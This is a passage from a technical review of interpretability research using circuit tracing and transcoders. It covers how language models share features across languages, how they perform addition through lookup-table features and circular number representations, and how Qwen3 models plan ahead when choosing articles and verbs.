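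- **Operation:** the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. This took six times the normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times in all three languages.
- **Concept:** at the word for "small", they replaced features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
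- **Language:** at the last token, they replaced the early-layer features that indicate the language with those for another language. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared features, because features found in English had the same effect in French and Chinese. Sixfold activation is unnatural, but an arbitrary change of that size would be unlikely to produce a correct Chinese synonym.

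In Haiku, the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default output language.

### French and Spanish prompts in Gemma 2 2B

The August 2025 joint post by Lindsey and colleagues shows a Gemma 2 2B graph for the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', without an intervention. In its announcement of the open tools, Anthropic also mentions work on multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and refers readers to a demonstration notebook for the analysis.

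Hanna and colleagues published an intervention on a different prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Gemma 2 2B normally continues it with "baloncesto en la NBA". In their PLT graph, they labelled separate groups of features for basketball, sports, playing and "Spanish / non-English text". The language group has 13 features, all in layers 17 to 25, roughly the last third of the model.

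They set the features in this group to −2 times their original value at every token except the beginning-of-text token, and kept this change in place while Gemma generated a continuation. Gemma wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The output language therefore depends on these features, at least when they are reversed.

Hanna and colleagues saw the basketball features only in the graph and did not intervene on them. The new continuation is still about basketball (although Jordan never played for Boston), which suggests that the concept persisted when the language changed. But they show only one sampled continuation.

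The experiment also differs somewhat from the language swap in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues changed early features that detect the language of the prompt, whereas the Spanish features in Gemma are close to the output. Hanna and colleagues also removed a language without replacing it with another. Gemma's return to English fits the idea of an English default, but reversing a group labelled "non-English text" might well produce English even without such a default. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones would match the Haiku experiment more closely.

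Languages can share a mechanism even when the signals inside it differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared the circuits Gemma 2 2B uses on matching prompts in four languages. The circuits clustered by language, which suggests that language-specific signals pass through the same components. Languages with similar syntax or a common ancestry tended to have more similar circuits, though this result is based on only six pairs of languages.

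### Models trained on five languages

The most extensive tracing study so far is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025). They trained their own models to control the mix of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, learned from web text, and four 4-layer models, each with about 68 million, learned from simple stories in translation. Within each group, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text. They also trained a 12-layer model without any English and included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

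They trained CLTs for these models and gave each feature $f$ a multilingual score. Let $p_l$ be the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 1 if it is equally active in all five, and 0.43 if its activity is split evenly between two.

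For all four mixtures, the average score in the 12-layer models was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English followed the same curve, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared features can develop without English as a common reference point.

Llama 3.2 1B had a similar curve, apart from a jump in the last layer that Harrasse and colleagues think may come from the way the CLT trained. Because of limited GPU memory, they had to use a much narrower CLT for Llama, with about 4 features for every entry in the model's vector, compared with 32 for the small models. A narrow CLT can make features look more multilingual than they are, because when there are too few features, one may respond to unrelated tokens in several languages.

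*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a less clear pattern in the same Llama model using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating its MLPs. Language-specific features and features shared by two to eight languages were both mostly in the middle to late layers. Eight was about half of the languages in the study, so this result does not show where features common to all of them lie.

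Harrasse and colleagues also tried to change the output language. They set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but they usually had to change more features or search over intervention strengths to make it the top answer. This experiment is closer in design to Haiku's language swap than the Spanish experiment is, but the effect was less clean.

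One of their tasks, similar to Anthropic's opposites prompt, asked for the opposite of "men" in each language. They found a group of features for men and women in most of the graphs. The model trained on 90% English failed in Arabic, and its Arabic graph lacked this group. When they activated the group and suppressed features that copied "men", the model answered correctly. They searched over strengths from 1 to 30 for the men-and-women features and from −30 to −1 for the copying features, so the result shows that the features can produce the answer, but not that they would at normal activation levels. It also shows that a model can have a concept that doesn't become active in a language with little training data.

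The study's figures for overlap between languages are not a reliable measure of sharing because they conflict with its definition of a language-specific feature. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 84% of other languages' specific features overlap with those of English, depending on the training mixture, and that the other languages overlap with each other by 89% on average in the 20% mixture. But they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if its activating sequences were split evenly between them, which cannot be true of most features.

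### When the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied three larger models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main experiment needed no transcoders. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream vector at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

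The control used a vector copied from the good translation of an unrelated sentence. If the vector from the matching sentence works better than this one, it supplies content as well as a language, and if the two work equally well, both supply only a language. The table shows the layer at which each effect appeared.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice of a specific other language |
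|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, although in Llama the switch to English is gradual and overlaps slightly with when the content appears. The English signal appears before the final choice of language, which fits the default to English that Lindsey and colleagues described in Haiku.

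The experiment is weaker evidence that the content is independent of language. The cleanest translation test used pairs of runs with the same output language, so the copied vector may already have contained information about particular words in that language. Qian and Scherrer also used multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In Gemma, copying the vector from the successful run gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the control stayed near the 25% expected by chance. But the answers were letters from A to D, so the vector may have carried over only the chosen letter and not the meaning of the passage.

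They then tried to switch the language with individual features from sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, using whole vectors at the layer where the switch begins moved 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Using three to seven hand-checked features per layer left the share of English at its normal 0% to 5%, even at four times the strength. The features also failed in Qwen. In Llama, the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors too poorly to test the features.

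This does not contradict the Spanish result in Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues changed 13 features across several layers, at almost every token and throughout generation, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one vector at the end of the prompt. A failed swap with a few features at one position is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks separate representations of language and content.

### Whether sharing grows with size

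Open models with as few as 178 million parameters have features shared across languages in their middle layers and more language-specific features near the input and output. The claim that larger models share more features across languages is based on Anthropic's comparison of Haiku with one smaller model.

For that comparison, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each layer and pair of languages, they recorded the sets of features, $F_A$ and $F_B$, that were active anywhere in the two versions of a paragraph. Their measure of overlap was

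$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and the two share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct features, or 33%. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline.

Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, and the gap was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic summarises the result as Haiku having more than twice the smaller model's proportion of shared features.

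Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two may differ in training data as well as size. The measured overlap between languages also depends on the transcoders. If one transcoder has a single feature for "large" and another has a separate feature for each language, the second will show less overlap even when the models are alike.

In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that overlap also rises with the length of the text. To check whether stray activations were inflating the measure, they compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of the French versions. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Jermyn and Gurnee take this as evidence that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, a small model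 might score lower partly because it represents the meaning of the Chinese text less fully, and not because it organises languages differently.

The open-model studies do not settle the question. Harrasse and colleagues found no rise and fall in their 4-layer models and suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But their 4-layer and 12-layer models also differed in depth and training text, so size may not be the reason. Qian and Scherrer's study used three models from different families and measured the order of events, not the amount of sharing.

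Transcoders now exist for several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so researchers can directly test feature sharing across languages. They have compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on a Spanish article task, but that task tests planning. A test of sharing would need the same translated paragraphs for every model, transcoders of similar quality, and a separate check of how well each model understands each language.

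## Addition in small open models

Addition is a convenient test for circuit tracing because researchers can list every problem in a range and check a feature or neuron on all of them. Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps, estimating the size of the sum along one path and computing the last digit along another. The most detailed studies of an open model use Llama 3.1 8B. They also found neurons for the last digit, but some of their results fit a different description, in which the model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation.

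### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to the prompt "calc: 36+59=" along two paths. On the path for approximate size, features for adding a number near 57 activate features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activate features for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 activate features for adding such a number, which activate features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This path finishes with features for sums ending in 5.

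Neither path alone determines the sum, since a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94 and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 95. Only 95 both ends in 5 and lies within five of 92. The complete graph also contains a path of intermediate precision, and late features for numbers ending in 95 combine the results.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the last-digit and size paths were separate by reversing groups of features. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. When they reversed the features for the rough size of either number, the size path weakened but the last-digit path did not. Haiku probably did not reach 98 by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself, because reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give an answer ending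 in 2.

### Lookup tables and operand plots

A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like one entry in a memorised addition table, so Anthropic's researchers call it a lookup-table feature. Other lookup-table features cover ranges, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60.

The researchers used operand plots to recognise these features. An operand plot is a 100 by 100 grid with one square for each addition problem using two numbers from 0 to 99. The colour of a square shows how active the feature is at the equals sign of that problem. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes. One that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, because problems with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A lookup-table feature for last digits produces separate dots at regular intervals, and one for approximate sizes produces a single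 patch. The plots make it easy to distinguish a feature for 6 plus 9 from one for all sums ending in 5, which is hard to do from a few text examples.

Lookup tables are necessary because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs describe the two numbers separately, this value is some function of the first number plus some function of the second. Call it $p(a,b)$. It then follows that

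$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both problems on the left. It would then also exceed the threshold on at least one problem on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that identifies particular combinations, and later features can then collect all the combinations with the same result.

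To look for a general procedure, the researchers selected features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and calculated how strongly each could directly influence the others, regardless of the prompt. Most connections made sense and ran from features for single numbers to lookup-table features and then to features for sums. Anthropic's 18-layer research model, which has different capabilities from Haiku, had related features arranged in the same basic way, and 2,931 of them were prominent on two-digit addition. Its patterns were less clear than Haiku's, and it performed much better with "calc:" in front of the problem.

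Haiku also uses lookup-table features outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active just before the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the reversals, because the swap produced the specific final digit expected from 9 plus 9.

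### Digit neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues looked for the same types of feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the neuron-tracing method they had applied to state capitals. They turned the 10,000 problems into chat questions and calculated each neuron's contribution to the answer, $R_v$, for each one.

They then measured how well this contribution separated one class of problems from the rest. For sums ending in 7, for example, let $x^+$ be a random problem whose sum ends in 7 and $x^-$ a random problem whose sum does not. The neuron's score is

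$$\text{AUROC}(v) = P\left(R_v(x^+) > R_v(x^-)\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about the class. Scores of 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, but at 0 the contribution is always lower for the class.

| Type of feature | Result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the sum | Found, as in Haiku | Layer 21, neuron 10677 |
| Tens digit of the sum | Found, with less regular patterns | Layer 28, neuron 9549 |
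| Remainder after dividing the sum by a number other than 10 | New; found for 2 and 5 only | Layer 21, neuron 9178 |

Each of the ten possible last digits had at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999, and its plot shows the same diagonal lines as Haiku's features. As a check, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, which carry partial information about the last digit because 2 and 5 divide 10. For numbers that share no factor with 10 other than 1, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

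The neurons for the tens digit are harder to interpret because their plots are noisier, so Arora and colleagues suggest that they may instead estimate the overall size of the sum, like the features on Haiku's size path. The scores are evidence against this for some digits. Problems whose sum has a 4 in the tens place are split roughly equally between sums in the 40s and sums in the 140s. A neuron that responded to only one of these ranges could score at most about 0.77. The best neuron for a tens digit of 4 scored 0.965, so it must respond to both ranges, which a simple estimate of size would not do.

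Llama has every type of feature in the table, but the search did not cover everything found in Haiku. The study defined every class by the sum, so neurons for a single number or for one entry in a lookup table would score badly. A perfect neuron for 6 plus 9, in either order, would be active on only 200 of the 1,000 problems whose sums end in 5, so it would score 0.6, below the 0.8 needed to make the list. The study replicates Haiku's features for sums but does not establish whether Llama has lookup-table neurons.

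The neurons' automatic descriptions would not have revealed their role either. For example, the description for one neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 concerns years in texts about US presidents. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) had already reported neurons of this kind in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Arora and colleagues add an estimate of how much the neurons contribute to the answer, but that is weaker evidence than switching the neurons off.

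### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, switched off addition neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B while studying questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. They found that Llama adds ordinary numbers first (6 + 8 = 14) and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama does not find the answer by moving six places around it.

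To locate the addition, they trained a method called distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the residual stream, the columns of a matrix $R$, that carry one piece of information. They could then copy that piece alone from one prompt into another:

$$h' = h + R\left(R^{\top} h_{other} - R^{\top} h\right)$$

For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer "December". At the last token, such swaps worked in more than 95% of cases just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps using the directions for the answer worked almost perfectly. Layer 18 is therefore where Llama combines the two inputs. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate, and swaps before the MLP worked only about 60% of the time.

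Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in this MLP that write mainly in the answer's directions. For plain addition they found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. These included all but one of the neurons that passed the same threshold for hours, weekdays or months. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent, with the calendar tasks limited to steps within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in layer 18 set to zero | Chance |
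|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |

The fourth column makes the result convincing because removing more than 99% of the layer and keeping just the 28 important neurons lowers the addition score by only 8 points. Removing those 28 neurons is weaker evidence, since it might damage the calculation for many reasons. The result covers one layer, and the rest of the model is still needed to process the numbers, move them to the last token and produce the answer.

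The calendar tasks show that Llama reuses its addition neurons, much as Haiku uses a lookup-table feature to work out a journal's date. When the researchers copied the directions representing the answer from a question about months into an addition prompt, Llama gave the sum they expected, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. It even distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September. When Llama had answered the calendar question wrongly, such as for twenty months after October, the copied information still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of its calendar errors therefore occur after the addition, when it converts the sum to a month.

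Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined the same layer through transcoders. They used the same criterion to select features that write in the answer's directions, and found 87 among the 131,072 features of the widest public transcoder they tested. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered it to 23.6%, close to the 24.1% in the original study. The transcoder therefore captures most of what these neurons do.

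Of the 87 features, 63 closely match individual neurons in what they write, and their operand plots resemble those of the neurons. The other 24 match poorly, and only 10 of them are active on addition problems. Removing only these 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 caused. The two groups may partly compensate for each other, in which case the 24 have some role in addition.

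### Numbers on a helix

The 28 neurons' computation does not at first seem like a lookup table. Each neuron's activation rises and falls at regular intervals as the sum increases. Feucht and colleagues sorted the neurons into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream, where the sum appears as a direction, like the hand of a clock.

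Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had proposed this kind of mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that a model's internal vector for a number $a$ can be approximated as a fixed linear transformation of

$$\left[\,a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \ldots\right]$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while each pair goes round a circle. A point that moves forward while it circles traces a helix. When the researchers kept only this part of the vectors, the models still performed much of the task.

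In this account, the model adds numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 lies at 216 degrees, once complete turns are removed, and 59 lies at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is the position of 95. In coordinates, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the two angles, the rule is

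$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

These formulas require multiplication, which Llama's neurons can do because each one multiplies two weighted sums of its input. In 17 of the 28 neurons on the hours task, one sum responds mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours to add. In plain addition, both sums respond to both numbers.

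Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer. They learned the planes from addition problems and used them to set a new sum in calendar questions. On average the answers changed to match, but the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength. The method also largely failed on some prompts, so other information must influence the answer too. In a milder test, they set two neurons for odd and even sums to zero, and Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This supports the role of the period of two and suggests that the short periods sharpen an answer that the longer ones have already narrowed down.

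### Lookup tables or circles

Researchers from Anthropic and several other groups argue in the joint August 2025 post that transcoders break this kind of geometric structure into lookup tables. If so, the lookup tables in Haiku's graphs could partly be an artifact of the transcoders.

A transcoder's structure makes this plausible. Each feature has one input direction and a threshold, so it responds to one section of a circle, and several features are needed to cover the whole circle. The argument about sums of 5 also applies. A transcoder feature applies a threshold to a single weighted sum, so it cannot recognise the sum of two numbers in one step. Llama's neurons do not have this restriction because they multiply two weighted sums. A transcoder may therefore need several features to imitate one neuron, and each could look like a separate table entry.

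In layer 18 of Llama, however, this seems to have happened very little. The 63 well-matched features correspond to 28 neurons, a little over two per neuron. A transcoder needs about two features to represent a neuron anyway, because a neuron's activation can be negative and a feature's cannot. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the features repeat at the same intervals as the neurons. They selected only features that write strongly in the answer's directions at one layer, so the transcoder may contain lookup tables elsewhere. Haiku's CLT also works across layers and could behave differently.

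Some neurons can be described as part of either a lookup table or a rotation. In the hours task, neuron 8887 multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. One is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product picks out a combination of inputs, as an entry in a lookup table does. But the neuron's output fits a rotation, because it writes to the circle with period 5, where it and the other neurons of that period together point to the answer.

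The two accounts therefore seem to describe much the same mechanism at different levels. Haiku's last-digit path corresponds to the periods of 2, 5 and 10, and its size path corresponds to the longer periods and the linear part of the helix. Anthropic's researchers likewise see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. But they also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few regular waves cannot describe these features. The helix is an approximation, and these features may account for some of what it misses.

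A direct test would remove one supposed table entry and check the model's answers to every addition problem. If the model stores a separate entry for 6 plus 9, errors should appear only on problems with those last digits. If the entry is part of a circular representation of digits, errors should also appear on problems with other last digits. The journal experiment shows that Haiku's entries can be swapped, but it covers only one citation.

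### Carries and separate digits

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Their graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of a carried 1.

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need a separate carry step because one path estimates the whole sum and the other computes its last digit. The estimate already includes anything a person would carry, and the last digit determines which nearby number is correct. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. A larger error would tend to give the right last digit with the wrong tens digit.

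Representing numbers on circles also removes the need for a separate carry step. For example, 95 is the only number below 100 that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, 15 when divided by 20, and 45 when divided by 50. Llama can therefore find the tens digit of a sum without first working out whether the last digits add up to more than 9, provided the longer periods are accurate. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the additional errors were on problems where both numbers were large. They suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

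Other evidence suggests that models treat the digits more separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues (2025) report distinct groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and find that intervening on one group can change its digit without affecting the others. This does not rule out the circles, since a neuron that repeats every 10 steps affects mainly the last digit and one that repeats every 100 steps affects mainly the tens. But if the tens neurons receive only the tens digits of the two numbers, they cannot distinguish 36 + 59, which has a carry, from 31 + 52, so information about the carry has to reach them another way.

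How a model splits numbers into tokens affects when it has to compute each part of a sum. Llama 3.1 writes any number up to 999 as one token, so it can produce all the digits of an answer such as 95 at once. Gemma and Qwen models write one digit per token. They write the 9 before the 5, so they have to compute the carry from the last digits one token before they write the last digit of the answer.

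## Planning ahead in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters

Working out a carry one token early involves looking ahead only slightly, while rhyming poetry can require looking much further ahead. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a rhyme. If a model ignores the rhyme until the last word, it may already have written a sentence that no rhyming word can finish. The main circuit-tracing study of planning in open models covers five sizes of Qwen3 and found much less planning than Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

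### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku might have improvised, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense, or it might have planned the last word first. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that Haiku does not plan.

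The graph for "rabbit" was evidence of planning instead. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with that sound. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then activate "say rabbit" features just before the end of the second line. The candidate features seem to be ordinary word features, not specific to planning. For example, a "green" feature that the researchers found in another poem is active on that word in many kinds of text.

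They tested the graph in four ways:

- **Position:** they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated the "green" feature, at one token of the prompt after another. This changed the probability of the final word only at the line break.
- **Earlier words:** in a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.
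- **The whole line:** they let Haiku rewrite the second line 500 times under each intervention. It changed the structure of the line to reach the new last word.
- **Other poems:** they activated the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

Sample lines illustrate the last two results. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature active, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases, the earlier words in the line lead naturally to the last one.

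Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the injected feature overrode the rhyme scheme. The 70% therefore measures how well a strong outside signal can set the ending, not how often Haiku plans without one. The evidence for how often it plans on its own is thinner, since only about half of the poems had features for planned words. Jacopin (2026) also points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the Haiku paper gives no steering strength for these experiments. The criterion for success may also have been lenient, because one of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

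### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions that researchers can test on any model. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and represents some later token or concept $t$. The first condition, forward planning, requires this representation to cause $t$ to appear at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. Requiring $k > 1$ excludes the next token, which every language model has to represent in order to write it. The second condition, backward planning, requires the same representation to shape the words before $t$.

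The second condition is much harder to meet. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the model meets the first condition. To meet the second, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

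Many earlier studies used a weaker standard. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and counted the model as planning if the probe could predict a later word. Hanna and Ameisen object that when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its later output is highly predictable but requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the second problem by repeating a probing experiment from Dong and colleagues (2025). They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story, and the models continued it with a sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in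 every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the new animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the old one.

This shows that the information the probe read at the last token mostly did not determine the animal. A plan could still be stored somewhere else, because attention could retrieve the rest of the original prompt. The sentences also gave little sign of backward planning. One describes the fox as "small" and "curious", which would suit many other animals.

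### Choosing the right word before the planned one

The smallest case of planning has $k = 2$. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave an example in a comment reproduced on the forum LessWrong under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, it has to choose "astronomer" before it can start its answer with "An" instead of "A". Olah called this "very, very small scale planning".

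Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks on this principle for the chat-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In each, the model has to write a short grammatical word whose form depends on the word after it. A typical prompt for the first task gives one completed example and then "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The second task uses small subtractions. If there are five dogs and four leave, for example, the model should write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1". The third repeats the first in Spanish, where the article is "el" or "la" depending on the gender of the noun.

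In the first task, 353 of the 458 examples need "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each form separately. Recall for "an" is the share of examples needing "an" in which the model's most likely next token was "an".

| Task | Examples | Less common form | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | an | 0.6B and 1.7B: zero; 4B and 8B: increasing with size; 14B: above 0.8 |
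| is / are | 360 | is | 0.6B and 1.7B: failed; 4B: just below chance; 8B and 14B: perfect |
| el / la | 411 | la | Increased with size but never above 0.6 |

Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model, and all did well on "are". The improvement with size therefore came almost entirely from the less common forms, where a model has to depart from its usual choice.

To test whether small models fail because they do not know the answer, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article or verb and let the models write the next word. In the subtraction task, all the models gave the correct number after the correct verb. The smaller ones did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb. In the article task, even the smaller models often produced the expected noun after the right article, but less reliably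 than the larger ones. Missing vocabulary may therefore explain some of their errors in that task.

From 1.7B upwards, the base models had higher recall of "an" than the chat-trained versions, but no base model reached high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, whereas chat training puts more emphasis on mathematics.

### Features for the planned word

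Hanna and Ameisen used the circuit-tracer library to study how the models choose the article. Their transcoders were per-layer rather than cross-layer, with 163,840 features in each layer. Both the study and the library have close ties to Anthropic.

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, and these activate features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen then wrote a rule to find such planning features automatically in every example. A feature counts if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or responds to it in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activate it most.

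To test these planning features, they set them to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting them raised it considerably, but both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an". In the subtraction task, the interventions likewise affected "is" but not "are". This makes sense if the models write the common form by default and need information about the next word only to override it.

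As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them never produced the improvement. Boosting the planning features worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so these features can still influence the article when the models get it wrong, but they are often not active enough. On prompts that needed "an", the 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both.

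#### Blocking the indirect effects

These results have a simpler possible explanation. The "accountant" feature might happen to write partly in the direction that raises the logit of "an". Leaving aside attention and normalisation, its direct push towards "an" is

$$a\; w_{dec} \cdot (u_{an} - u_{a})$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $w_{dec}$ is the vector it writes, and $u_{an}$ and $u_{a}$ are the directions from which the model computes the two logits. If this product were large, a feature for the noun would favour the right article without any intermediate step.

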